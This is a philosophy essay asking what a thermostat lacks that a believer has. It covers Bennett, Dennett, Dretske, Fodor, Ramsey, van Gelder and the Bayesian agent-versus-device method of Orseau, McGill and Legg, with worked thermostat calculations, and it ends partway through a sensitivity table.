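Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, turns the point about grouping into a rule that he calls the unity condition. A system really has beliefs and desires only if there is some class of its inputs and outputs that meets two requirements:

- A single account in terms of belief and desire covers the whole class. On every occasion, the system did what it did because it thought that this was the way to get a certain kind of goal, G.
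- No single mechanistic generalisation covers the whole class.

Bennett uses "a single mechanistic generalisation" to mean one that links one sensory kind of input with one motor kind of output. For example, a sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detected a certain chemical in the water. We could describe this without mentioning food, so we have no reason to say that the creature wants food. Another animal might respond to many different sights, sounds and smells by running, digging or climbing. We have to mention food to say what unites these stimuli and movements, because the stimuli are alike only in being evidence of a way to get food, and the movements only in being likely to get it.

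We can apply the condition to the hallway thermostat, starting with the account in terms of belief. On this account, the thermostat closes its contacts whenever it "thinks" that doing so will bring the hall to the temperature it "wants". Bennett agrees that this account has the right form, and says that a thermostat shows the bare skeleton of intentionality. He says the drinks machine that Dennett discussed lacks even this, because it does nothing in order to get coins.

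The thermostat responds only to the temperature of its coil, so its inputs all belong to one sensory kind. Its outputs are equally uniform, because it can only close or open its contacts. One generalisation therefore covers everything it does: the contacts close when the coil cools to 19 °C and open when it warms to 21 °C. We can state this without referring to beliefs or to 20 °C as a goal. Turning the lever to a new set point makes no difference, since Bennett counts inputs that differ only in the setting of a few parameters as one kind.

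The thermostat meets the first requirement but not the second. Bennett concludes that the account of its beliefs is *false*, even if it is philosophically interesting.

The philosopher Donald Davidson understood the condition to mean that a creature would no longer count as having beliefs if we discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. Bennett answered that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether we know about it. This solves the observer problem more neatly than Dennett did. The engineer and the householder should both deny that the thermostat has beliefs, though the householder's mistake would be more understandable.

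It is less clear why failing the condition should make the belief account false rather than just unnecessary. Bennett appeals to how people would react to an example. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue and catches a fly seems to want the fly. If we found that one simple mechanism linked the fly's position to the tongue's movement, he thinks we would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop thinking the chameleon had wanted anything. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still have real beliefs about them. Bennett was willing to deny this if the creature made one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus. But people who say "so that's all it was" might mean only that they no longer need to mention what the chameleon wants. McCarthy could say something similar about the thermostat, that ascribing beliefs to it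 is legitimate but not very useful.

### A device with more than one way to warm a room

Suppose the householder replaces the thermostat with a device that can start the boiler, open the blinds or open a window. If it senses only that the hall is cold, it can't reliably select the action that will work. Bennett remarks that it would be magic if a single kind of stimulus always led to whichever of several movements would work. The device therefore also needs a light sensor and an outdoor thermometer.

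| What it senses when the hall is cold | What it does |
|---|---|
| strong sunlight on the glass | opens the blinds |
| no strong sunlight, but warmer air outside than inside | opens the window |
| neither | starts the boiler |

The description "It wants the hall warm and does whatever it thinks will warm it" covers all three rows. If we describe only the sensors and motors, the rows have little in common apart from the cold hall, and we can't predict from the cold alone which motor will run. By Bennett's condition, the case for attributing beliefs to this device is stronger than the case for attributing them to the thermostat.

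The claim is still not very strong, because the table has only three rows. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree. He thinks talk of belief is fully justified when thousands of different mechanisms serve one goal, and not justified at all when only one mechanism does. For many cases in between, his verdict is "permissible but not very good".

The number of mechanisms also depends on how we count them. In a real device, one chip would probably read all the sensors and run all the motors, and every signal that reached the chip would be a voltage. If that meant the device had only one kind of input, a person would have only one kind too, since nerves carry similar electrical signals from the eyes and ears. For the unity condition to be useful, we have to count sunlight and warm air as different kinds of input for the device, as we count sights and smells for an animal.

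In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) replied that a concept one theorist sees as unifying may strike another as "inflationary shorthand" for a list of separate reflexes. The table above is such a list, and a patient critic could write a longer one for a dog. Dennett thinks that no system, including a person or an animal, always responds to reasons, though some come closer than others.

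A good explanation of a thing's behavior should let us predict what it will do next, not just list what it has done so far. Bennett saw that his condition did not guarantee this. Suppose Joe knows about forty cities that elect their councils by wards, and he hates each for a different reason. "Joe hates cities with wards" is true of all the ones he knows, but it gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next one. Similarly, an animal might have its different ways of getting food only by coincidence. Bennett therefore adds that there must be some reason why the system has *many* mechanisms that serve the same goal. The reason may be that such mechanisms helped its ancestors survive, that a designer included them for the sake of the goal, or that the animal learns from experience what works.

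If we know that a designer gave the device three ways to keep the hall warm, we have some reason to expect a fourth, such as closing a door left open. If the device also learns, we can expect it to stop opening the blinds once a new building across the street blocks the sun. The thermostat has a designer too, but it has only one method and can't learn another, so saying that it wants the hall warm doesn't lead us to expect any further behavior.

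Dennett agreed that evolution or learning can justify such expectations, but said he did not yet see how this differed from what he had been saying. He and Bennett still disagreed about whether a thermostat is a very poor example of a believer or not an example at all. Bennett thought that even when something comes in degrees, some things "fall right off the bottom end of the scale".

### Thermostats built in different ways

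Thermostats arguably meet the unity condition after all. The description "it believes that the hall is too cold" applies to bimetallic, mercury and electronic thermostats, while no single account of moving parts covers all three. This argument restates McCarthy's point about the constancy of beliefs in Bennett's terms.

As Bennett states it, however, the condition concerns the inputs and outputs of one system. If differences between systems could satisfy it, a hallway thermostat would have beliefs partly because other thermostats contained mercury or chips, and it would lose those beliefs if every manufacturer switched to bimetal. Besides, Bennett does not mention metal in his mechanistic generalisation. "The switch closes when its temperature falls to 19 °C" is true of both a thermostat with a chip and one with a coil.

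Dennett's own examples suggest that differences in construction have little to do with belief. He illustrates the *design* stance with an alarm clock that a traveller can set without knowing what is inside it. To show what the Martians would miss about the stockbroker, he observes that there are also indefinitely many ways of being a spark plug. Understanding an engine requires realising that different devices could fit into the same socket and do the same job. The comparison works well as an answer to the Martians, but differently built spark plugs share a function, and hardly anyone would say that they have beliefs.

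A single description can cover many kinds of thermostat without mentioning belief. A defender of belief could object that thermostats differ in design as well as material. Some have a dead band of half a degree, some start early in the morning so that the hall is warm by seven, and some turn the flame up and down instead of switching it on and off. The rule with 19 and 21 °C in it doesn't cover these, whereas "it wants the hall at about 20 °C and acts on what it believes about the temperature" covers them all. But "it keeps the hall at about 20 °C by responding to the air at its sensor" covers them all too. Dennett notes that one can describe a design at many levels of abstraction, and this is a more abstract description of the same design. Because it mentions the sensor, it also explains why a candle underneath will turn off the heating.

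The design stance becomes inadequate when knowing what a machine is for and what it can sense doesn't tell us what it will do. Dennett said in 1971 that the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way, and that an opponent did better to ask what the best move would be. The device with the blinds and the window shows the problem on a small scale. If its outdoor thermometer is in direct sun on a freezing day, it may open the window and make the hall colder. We would fail to predict this if we assumed that it uses whichever method will warm the hall, but we would succeed if we assumed that it uses whichever method it *thinks* will warm the hall. Because the device has only three methods, we could have predicted this just as easily from the table. If it had three hundred methods, and sensors that it used to check one another, very few people could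 write out or use the table, but the sentence about what it thinks would be no longer.

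## What does a thermostat lack that a clear case of a believer has?

If Anna believes that the hall is too cold, her belief is about the hall, it may be false, and she can draw conclusions from it. Under Bennett's unity condition, the thermostat has no beliefs because its behavior involves so few kinds of input and output. Other philosophers have looked for what the thermostat lacks in its internal state, in that state's connection to the hall, or in how that state came to control the boiler.

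### The same controller on a tank or a train

Dennett starts by allowing the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, including that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that the way to warm the room is to start the boiler. But he thinks this is too generous, because the thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so he replaces the words with letters. The thermostat can believe that the A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K.

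The letters could stand for many things, because the same controller can do other jobs. In an electronic thermostat, a chip might compare a voltage from a temperature sensor with a voltage from the dial and close a switch when the sensor's voltage is too low. An engineer could connect the chip to a float in a water tank or to a train's speedometer without changing anything inside the chip.

| Where the chip is | A | F | G | K |
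|---|---|---|---|---|
| in a hallway | the hall | hot | cold | start the boiler |
| on a water tank | the tank | full | empty | open the inlet valve |
| on a train | the train | fast | slow | open the throttle |

The chip can go through the same states in all three places, so nothing about the state itself makes the one we described as "The room is too cold" about rooms or cold. Dennett still grants the state some meaning. While the chip controls the boiler in Anna's cellar, its state is about that boiler, but only because the two are connected. This meaning is minimal, and an engineer could quickly change it by connecting the chip to something else.

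McCarthy's notes on this lecture, *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), suggest a reply. He complained of a "Socratic inquisition" that asks us to define belief precisely enough to tell whether something has a belief in any possible state of the world. He thought concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. A theory that ascribes beliefs to thermostats can assume they are on the walls of rooms, so what the chip would believe on a train need not matter.

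This supports saying that the thermostat believes the room is cold, but it doesn't remove the difference between the thermostat and Anna. If she leaves the hall and takes a job driving trains, her belief that the hall is cold doesn't become a belief that the train is slow.

### Tying the states to the room

Dennett next imagines improving the thermostat until its states are about temperature in a fuller sense. Each improvement rules out some of the other things the letters could have stood for.

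1. **An eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering.** The state that a low reading produces can now also result from the sight of shivering people. This makes sense if the state is about cold. If we connected the device to a tank, the eye would tell it nothing about the water level.
2. **An ear, so that people can tell it how cold it is.** The state now has to fit what people mean when they say that a room is cold.
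3. **Some geography.** If the device learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. Trains in Winnipeg are not especially slow in December, or tanks especially empty, so the inference would be a bad one if the state were about speed or water.
4. **The ability to choose and buy fuel.** The device finds the cheapest reliable dealer. K must now be something that uses fuel, which opening an inlet valve does not.
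5. **The ability to check the weather stripping**, the material that seals gaps around doors and windows. A must now be an enclosed space that loses heat through gaps.

These additions also give each state more possible causes and effects. In the simple thermostat, only the sensor can produce the state "too cold", and that state can only close a switch. In the improved device, the same state can follow from a fact about Winnipeg and can lead to the conclusion that the fuel will run out by Friday.

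Dennett describes the narrowing using the concept of a model from logic, which is a way of assigning things to the terms in a set of sentences so that the sentences are true. The sentences about A, F, G and K have many models, including halls, tanks and trains. As we add sentences about shivering, Winnipeg and fuel dealers, fewer models remain. Dennett thinks that eventually only one is left in practice, though others always remain possible in principle.

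Dennett describes a constraint that runs in both directions between a device and its environment. Each state of the improved device suits only a very specific environment, and if someone moves the device to a new environment, its sensors detect the change and put it into a different state that suits the new one. A lock that fits only one key in ten thousand meets the first half of this constraint but has no beliefs about the key, so the first half isn't enough for belief. The simple chip doesn't meet even the first half, since it would control a train as readily as a hallway.

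Even people do not meet the constraint perfectly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. If someone swapped Anna with her double on Twin Earth, she would never notice. Dennett says her belief about "the boiler" is about the one in her own cellar because that is the boiler she is connected to, and that the same is true of the thermostat's belief. But the thermostat's chip cannot distinguish a hallway from a water tank, whereas Anna would notice a swap unless her new surroundings matched the old ones in almost every detail.

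Dennett concludes that no single addition, no "magic moment", turns a simple thermostat into something that really represents its surroundings. But he thinks the difference in degree is so large that we learn very little about how a person works inside by understanding a thermostat. Adding even ten per cent more inputs or abilities tends to make a system many times more complicated. A general-purpose eye, for instance, needs far more machinery than a detector of shivering objects. He suspects, but is not certain, that brains cope with this complexity by using something like a language, whose parts can combine in endless ways.

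A gradual series doesn't show that its first member has a little of what its last member has. One can build a heap of sand a grain at a time without any particular grain making it a heap, and a single grain is still not a small heap. Dennett's series is therefore compatible with the simple thermostat having no beliefs. It is harder to reconcile with the view, proposed by several philosophers, that one particular addition turns a mechanism into a believer.

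### How a state can be wrong

The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that a thermostat lacks a certain kind of history that believers have. He used the thermostat to introduce his account in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). A thermostat's metal strip bends as the temperature changes, so its curvature *indicates* the temperature, as a tree's rings indicate its age.

Indication in this sense can't be wrong. If there is smoke without fire, the smoke doesn't indicate a fire. But a belief can be false and still be about the same thing, so a theory of belief has to explain misrepresentation, in which an inner state represents something as being so when it is not.

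In an earlier paper, "Misrepresentation", Dretske answered by appealing to functions. The philosopher Edward Feser (2010) explains this with Dretske's example of a faulty doorbell. If the bell rings because of a short circuit, the ringing does not naturally mean that somebody has pressed the button, because nobody has. We still take it to mean that somebody has, because the bell's function is to signal when someone is pressing the button. Dretske calls this functional meaning, and it can be wrong.

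When the oven behind the wall makes the thermostat's coil warmer than the hall, the coil's curvature still indicates the coil's own temperature but no longer the hall's. We can call this an error only because the coil's function is to indicate the hall's temperature. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* describes this as the most popular approach to the problem of error, on which a structure that carries information can be in error only if carrying information is its function.

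A thermostat gets its function from its designer and from the householder who installed it. Dretske looked to biology for functions that did not depend on anyone's purposes. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets point the bacteria north and downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A researcher who holds a bar magnet nearby can make them swim up into that water and die. In that case, the bacteria's magnets seem to misrepresent where the safe water is.

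However, one could also say that the magnets have the function of indicating the direction of the local magnetic field. In that case they indicated it correctly, and the bacteria were just unlucky. We can't tell which description is correct from the bacteria's need for water without oxygen. This is a version of the disjunction problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a mental symbol for dogs that a blow to the head might also produce. We want to say that the symbol means dogs, and not "dogs or blows to the head". The same problem arises for the thermostat, since either a warm hall or a hot oven can warm the coil.

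Dretske thought that learning could determine whether an inner state is about something in the environment or only about the stimulus at the sensor. Suppose an animal can detect a predator by sight or smell, and can learn new signs of one, such as an alarm call or a certain kind of silence. The inner state that makes it flee can't have the function of indicating any particular sight or smell, because the list of stimuli that produce it keeps changing, while all of them remain signs of the predator. The thermostat has one sensor and can't acquire another, so nothing inside it determines whether its state is about the hall or only about the coil.

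### Why the strip controls the boiler

Dretske also wanted to explain how a thing's behavior could depend on what its states are about. When the strip bends, it closes the contacts because of its shape and position, and it would do so even if its shape indicated nothing.

His solution distinguishes triggering causes, which set a process off, from structuring causes, which explain why that process rather than another follows the trigger. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

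In the hallway, the triggering cause is the drop in temperature at ten past six, which bends the strip. The structuring causes are the steps the manufacturer and the electrician took to connect the strip to the boiler, perhaps twenty years ago. If the electrician had connected the strip to the garage door, the same drop in temperature would have opened the door.

The manufacturer used a bimetallic strip because its curvature indicates the temperature, so what the strip indicates helps to explain why its bending starts the boiler. But it does so only through the manufacturer's beliefs. If the manufacturer had wrongly believed that a strip of plain copper curls in the cold, they would have used one for the same reason, though its shape would have indicated nothing useful.

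An animal's learning need not involve anyone else's beliefs. In Stich's summary of Dretske's account, an inner state C indicates some condition F but at first has no effect on a movement M. Through conditioning, C comes to cause M *because* it indicates F. Indicating F is now C's function, which makes C a representation of F. Since C also helps shape behaviour, Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

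For example, a puppy has some inner state that occurs whenever the fridge door opens. At first the puppy ignores the sound, but after a few weeks in which the sound regularly precedes food, the same state makes the puppy run to the kitchen. If the sound had been unrelated to food, the connection between the state and the running would never have formed.

Dretske accepted that natural selection can give an inner state the function of indicating something. But he thought selection explains why there are animals with certain connections in their brains, not why a particular animal has them. On his view, a moth that dives by reflex when it hears a bat may represent the bat, but the moth does not dive because of anything it believes.

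### Crumpled shirts

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that thinking consists of operations on inner representations. Critics could ask why, if we need representations to explain how people respond to the world, we do not also need them to explain how single-celled animals do. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), he answered by distinguishing between kinds of property.

Fodor calls properties that appear in laws of nature *nomic*. Temperature is one, since there are laws about how metals expand as they warm. Light intensity is another. Being a crumpled shirt is not nomic, because no law of nature applies to crumpled shirts as such, which may be cotton or silk, white or striped.

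When a paramecium responds to light, or a thermostat to temperature, a law connects the property directly to the response, so we can explain the response without mentioning representations. But a person can pick out the crumpled shirts in a room, and no law connects being a crumpled shirt with the movements of her arm. Fodor argued that her senses detect properties such as brightness and colour, and that she infers from these and what she already knows that an object is a crumpled shirt. To do this, she needs an inner state that represents it as one. Fodor therefore proposed that a thing has mental representations if it can respond selectively to properties that are not nomic, meaning properties that do not figure in laws.

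A drinks machine seems to be a counterexample, because it accepts quarters and rejects most other things, yet no law of nature is about quarters. A metal disc is a quarter only because the United States Mint issued it. Fodor could reply that the machine really responds to weight and size, which do appear in laws of nature, and that all quarters have nearly the same weight and size. Crumpled shirts have no such simple physical property in common.

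One objection to this reply is that, if Fodor is right about how Anna recognises shirts, her senses also respond only to nomic properties, though to many of them in complicated combinations. In principle, one could explain what she does by listing those combinations, without mentioning shirts or representations. Fodor's distinction would then depend on how long the list has to be before we prefer the shorter explanation that does mention them. Brevity is a sensible reason to speak of representations, but it comes in degrees, as Dennett's additions do.

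### Responding and representing

Dretske and Fodor both tried to say which responses to the world involve representation. William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), thinks that many scientists and philosophers have been far too quick to find representation in states that merely respond. His "job description challenge" is to explain what an inner state does in a system that makes it *serve* as a representation. The state must have content, and that content must matter to how the system uses the state.

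Ramsey mainly argues against the idea that a state represents whatever reliably triggers it. He calls such states receptors and says they are better described as "relay circuits or causal mediators". Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, reports one of his examples, the immune system, which reacts reliably to infections although we would not say its job is to represent them.

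*Representation Re-construed* lists several things that would count as representations on the receptor view, including a gun's firing pin, which would represent whether someone has pulled the trigger. The pin reliably moves when someone pulls the trigger, and the gunsmith put it there for that reason, so it has everything that Dretske found in the thermostat's strip. Yet it just passes a push from one part of the gun to another, as the strip passes the effect of the cold to the boiler.

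*Representation Re-construed* agrees that it would be absurd to say that the firing pin represents anything, but rejects a different premise of the argument that receptors don't represent. Ward notes that Robert Rupert defends detectors as genuine mental representations when they are part of a cognitive system. On that view, a temperature-sensitive nerve in Anna's skin could help to represent the cold even though a very similar device on the wall does not. But this doesn't tell us what the thermostat lacks, because it leaves open what makes the rest of Anna a cognitive system.

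Ramsey does accept one sort of representation, in which a system uses an inner model of something, as a traveller uses a map. Philosophers call these *structural* representations. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, gives the usual definition of the correspondence involved. There is a set of inner states v with a relation V between them, a set of things h in the world with a relation H between them, and a function f that pairs each state with a thing, such that for every i and j:

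V(vᵢ, vⱼ) ↔ H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

On a map, V might be "is to the left of" and H "is to the west of". The dot for Paris is to the left of the dot for Berlin if, and only if, Paris is west of Berlin.

The thermostat's coil fits this definition, which is a problem for Ramsey. Let the states be the positions of the coil, let V be "is more tightly curled than", and let H be "is colder than". One position is more tightly curled than another exactly when it corresponds to a colder temperature. The thermostat also depends on this correspondence, since a coil that warmed and cooled with the hall but kept its shape could not work the switch. Several critics, including Morgan (2013) in *Representations gone mental*, conclude that detectors are structural representations too.

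Artiga thinks the two sides mean different things by *using* a structure. A cricket has cells that respond to the ultrasound of hunting bats. If we treat such a cell as either on or off, the cricket uses each state separately, fleeing when the cell is on and not when it is off, but never uses the relation between the two states. Someone planning a journey with a map uses the relations between the dots to find out how far apart the cities are and which comes first.

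By this stricter standard, the thermostat is like the cricket. It closes its contacts in one position of the coil and opens them in another, but it never compares two positions to find out, say, how fast the hall is cooling. Artiga is not convinced that the stricter standard saves Ramsey's view. If we have to keep adding requirements, such as richness or the ability to use a model when the thing it models is absent, then those requirements, rather than structure as such, may be what makes something a representation.

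Ward then turns from states that describe the world to states that direct what a system does, such as the position of the thermostat's lever, which sets the temperature to be maintained. Ward argues that such a state represents an outcome only if it could bring that outcome about through different behaviours. For instance, an intention to get one last ingredient for dinner may lead someone to a shop, a neighbour or the garden. The heart moves nutrients around the body in only one way, so nothing in it represents that outcome. By this test, the lever's position does not represent a hall at 20 °C, because it can bring the hall to that temperature only through the boiler.

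Ward acknowledges a difficulty with counting behaviours. One could say that a heart beating 80 times a minute is doing something different from one beating 90 times, and that running the boiler for ten minutes and running it for forty are different ways of warming the hall. Ward suggests that the purpose of the explanation may determine which differences count, but admits that whether something is a representation would then depend on the context.

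### The governor of a steam engine

One might suspect that talk of representation adds nothing to our understanding of any feedback device. In "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued for this in the case of James Watt's steam engine governor. Eighteenth-century steam engines tended to speed up or slow down as the steam pressure and the load changed. Watt's governor was a vertical spindle, turned by the engine, with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the engine sped up, the arms swung outwards and upwards, and a linkage partly closed the steam valve. When the engine slowed down, the arms dropped and the valve opened.

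Van Gelder contrasts this with an imaginary governor that works by computation. It would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. That device would use numbers to represent the speed and the pressure, while Watt's governor does the same job without them.

It is natural to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine. Van Gelder denies it. He describes the motion of the arms with an equation:

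d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n depends on the gearing, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r depends on friction. The first term on the right represents the rotation that swings the arms out, the second the gravity that pulls them down and the third the friction that slows their movement.

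If the engine runs steadily and fast enough to lift the arms, the left side and the last term are zero, which gives cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). The angle then corresponds exactly to the speed. With arms 30 cm long, it is about 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute and about 68° at 90. But while the speed is changing, which is when the governor has something to correct, the arms are still moving toward a new angle. Their angle then depends on the recent past as well as the present speed, and it is also changing that speed through the valve. Van Gelder thinks "represents" is too simple a word for two quantities that continuously affect each other.

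Van Gelder also offers a general test, which Ward quotes. We should say that a system contains representations if doing so lets us explain something about how it works that we could not explain before. Van Gelder thinks the equation and a similar one for the engine already explain everything.

William Bechtel replied in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* that people who explain systems in this way are mistaken if they think they have avoided states that stand in for something else. Watt added the arms because the speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly, so he needed something that varied with the speed and that a linkage could use. According to Bechtel, the arms stand in for the speed, and the valve responds to them because they do.

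Bechtel is right that someone who has only the equations might not see what the arms are for. But we can also explain their purpose by saying that they carry the effect of the speed to the valve, and a gunsmith could explain a firing pin in the same way. Bechtel and van Gelder can agree about everything the governor does and still disagree about how much a thing must do to count as a representation. Even if Bechtel is right that the arms represent the speed, a stand-in is much less than a belief. The thermostat's coil stands in for the temperature of the hall in his sense, and it could do so whether or not the thermostat believed anything.

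### Testing the proposals

A proposed feature explains what the thermostat lacks only if something must have it to be a believer. If a simple machine could have the feature, we must either accept that machine as a believer or conclude that the feature is not enough for belief.

| Proposed ingredient | Must a believer have it? | A modest machine that has it |
|---|---|---|
| A function that makes error possible without a designer's purposes (Dretske) | error yes, this source of it doubtful | a controller that learns its own cues |
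| Control acquired through learning (Dretske) | doubtful | the same controller |
| Response to properties outside the laws of nature (Fodor) | probably not | a doorbell camera that recognises parcels |
| Use of an inner model (Ramsey) | in some form, probably | a controller that simulates the house |
| One outcome, several possible behaviours (Ward) | probably not | the device with the boiler, blinds and window |
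| States tied to one subject by many connections (Dennett) | yes | only in part |

A belief must be able to be false, but it is less clear that this ability must come from a history of learning. Philosophers have imagined a man assembled by chance in a swamp, atom for atom like an ordinary person. He would talk and plan his day. On Dretske's account he would at first believe nothing, because none of his inner states would yet have acquired a function. Ramsey complains that such stories have been of little use to scientists, and they will certainly never happen. Still, most of us would be reluctant to deny that the man believed it was raining when he put up an umbrella.

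A simple machine can also learn. Suppose a heating controller has a light sensor that at first has no effect on the boiler. Over several weeks, the controller records that the hall overheats when the boiler runs on bright mornings, and it begins to leave the boiler off on those mornings. The sensor's state now controls the boiler because it indicates that the sun will warm the hall. The designer supplied only the rule for learning this connection, much as evolution supplied only the ability through which the puppy learned its interest in the fridge. If the puppy has a proto-belief, Dretske seems to have little reason to deny that the controller has one.

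A doorbell camera that alerts its owner when a parcel arrives meets Fodor's requirement about as well, since parcels vary in size, colour and shape, and no law of nature is about parcels. It also isn't obvious that a believer must be able to detect such things. An animal that could sense only warmth and salt, but remembered where it had found them and planned its route accordingly, would be a better candidate for belief than the camera.

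Ward's requirement applies to states that direct behaviour, so it bears more on wanting than on believing. An almost completely paralysed person who can communicate only by blinking may have as many beliefs as anyone else. Ward asks only what a state *could* bring about. This helps with such cases, because the person's intentions would lead to many different actions if their muscles worked. The device that can start the boiler or open the blinds or a window easily meets the requirement.

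The ability to use a model is more plausibly necessary for belief, at least if it includes the ability to represent what is not there. Anna can think about the cold hall while she is at work and decide to buy a thicker curtain. The thermostat's coil can be in its "too cold" state only when the coil itself is cold. But some heating controllers contain a simple mathematical model of the house. Before dawn, such a controller can calculate how warm the hall would be at 7:00 if the boiler started at 5:00 or at 5:30, and select the later time if the hall would still be warm enough. The calculation uses a state that represents the hall at 18 °C while the hall is still colder.

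None of these machines seems to be a clear case of a believer, and Dennett's additions suggest that this is because they can draw so few conclusions from what they detect. The controller that has learned about sunlight can use this only to leave the boiler off. It can't conclude that the milk on the windowsill will spoil, and the camera that recognises a parcel can't conclude that somebody has been to the house. If a man told us that his hall was on fire but drew no conclusions about heat, smoke, danger or his furniture, we would doubt that he believed it, even if fires reliably made him say so. The ability to draw such conclusions comes in degrees, and an engineer could enable the controller to draw a few dozen. Anna can draw more than anybody could list, and she can draw new ones whenever she learns something.

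## Can the choice between the two descriptions be calculated?

Dennett and Bennett both held that a description in terms of beliefs and desires should cover a machine's behaviour better than a mechanistic one does, and both judged this without calculating it. Researchers in AI and artificial life have since tried to calculate it from a record of what a machine sensed and did. Their methods give exact answers for a thermostat, but the answers vary a good deal with what goes into the calculation.

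### Devices, agents and Bayes' rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) is an early proposal of this kind. It describes a system as a *device* by giving a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and as an *agent* by giving a goal that it tries to achieve. Any system can be described either way, so the paper compares how probable each description makes the system's recorded behaviour. This distinction only roughly matches the one between mechanistic and mentalistic description, because the device description doesn't mention the system's parts. It is closer to the thermostat's three-line switching rule than to the account of the coil and the magnet.

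They compare the two descriptions by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If "device" and "agent" start out equally likely, then

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Here M_g is the probability that an agent, given the same inputs, would have acted as the record shows, and M_d is the same probability for a device. If the record is three times as probable for an agent as for a device, the probability that the system is an agent is 0.75.

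The observer doesn't know in advance which rule a device follows, so M_d is an average over many rules. In the experiments, a device reacts to its *context*, which consists of what it senses now and what it did last, and it has a separate habit in each context. Suppose there are A possible actions, the device has been in context c on T_c occasions, and it took action i on T_c,i of them. Then

M_d = ∏_c [(A − 1)! · ∏_i T_c,i! / (T_c + A − 1)!].

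M_d is high when the system does the same thing every time a context recurs. It is lower when there are many contexts, because the observer has to learn what the system does in each one separately.

For an agent with goal u, some actions are best at each step and the rest are errors. The observer doesn't know how often the agent errs, so the formula averages over every error rate from 0 to 1. With two possible actions, exactly one of them best at each step, the probability of the record comes to

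π_u = 1 / [(T + 1) · C(T, T⁺)],

where T is the number of steps, T⁺ is the number of steps at which the agent took the best action, and C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. If several actions are equally good, or there are several ways to err, each step also divides the result by the number of actions in the group that the agent chose from. M_g is the average of π_u over a list of goals.

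Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that reacts to the kind of cell in front of it and to its last move, or as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons. They steered it along various paths and calculated how well each description fitted. The table gives the negative logarithm of the probability, so a lower number means a better fit, and a difference of 2.3 is a factor of ten in probability.

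| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| to the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| along the walls, turning at each obstacle | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

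Most of these verdicts agree with what people would probably say, but several depend on choices the researchers made beforehand. The triangle that changed direction counts as an agent only because they allowed agents to switch goals now and then. Without that allowance, its agent score is 92.1 and it counts as a device. Neither description fits the random walker well, but the method assumes that one of the two must be right, and it gives a probability of 0.92 that the walker is a device. Orseau and colleagues admit that the wall-following triangle might seem to want to avoid walls, but reply that a simple rule explains its behavior without any goal. That is fair, but avoiding walls was also not among the four goals on their list.

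In principle, an observer could consider every rule and every goal that a computer program can express, and give more weight to the shorter ones. But a program that contains a goal and a general procedure for pursuing goals also counts as a device, so describing an agent as a device never makes the description longer by more than the length of that procedure. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which gives these devices less weight. Then everything may look like an agent, because the time needed to calculate an agent's best actions isn't penalised. To compensate, they propose penalising goals more heavily, for example by doubling the penalty for a goal's length. They don't argue that doubling is the right amount, and a different amount would change how some borderline systems are classified.

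### A thermostat on the knife edge

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat but do not apply their formulas to it. They say it is on a "knife edge" because its two descriptions, "if temperature is below the command, start heating" and "make sure the temperature is close to the command", are about equally simple. They take the example from Dennett's *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007) and report that he calls the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The explanation in terms of equal simplicity is their own, since being the simplest such artefact does not make the thermostat's two descriptions equally simple.

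We can check it with their formulas. Suppose we look at the hallway heating ten times and find it on all five times the hall is below 19 °C and off all five times the hall is above 21 °C. To keep the calculation short, let the device's context be only "cold" or "warm". The system did the same thing all five times in each context, so each contributes 5! · 0! / 6! = 1/6. This gives M_d = 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, or about 0.0278.

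For the agent, take three equally weighted goals:

- "Hold the hall at 20 °C" makes all ten actions right, so π_u = 1/11, or about 0.0909.
- "Make the hall as hot as possible" makes only the five cold steps right, so π_u = 1/(11 × 252), or about 0.0004.
- "Make the hall as cold as possible" makes only the five warm steps right, which also gives about 0.0004.

The average is about 0.0305, and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.0305 / (0.0305 + 0.0278), or about 0.52. This nearly even result depends on the particular record and goals, as we can see by changing one thing at a time.

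| Change to the calculation | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.52 |
| 100 steps, half of them cold | 0.90 |
| "hold 20 °C" as the only goal | 0.77 |
| ten goals, nine of them fitting as badly as "as hot as possible" | 0.25 |
| a fourth goal, "keep the hall away from 20 °C" | 0.62 |
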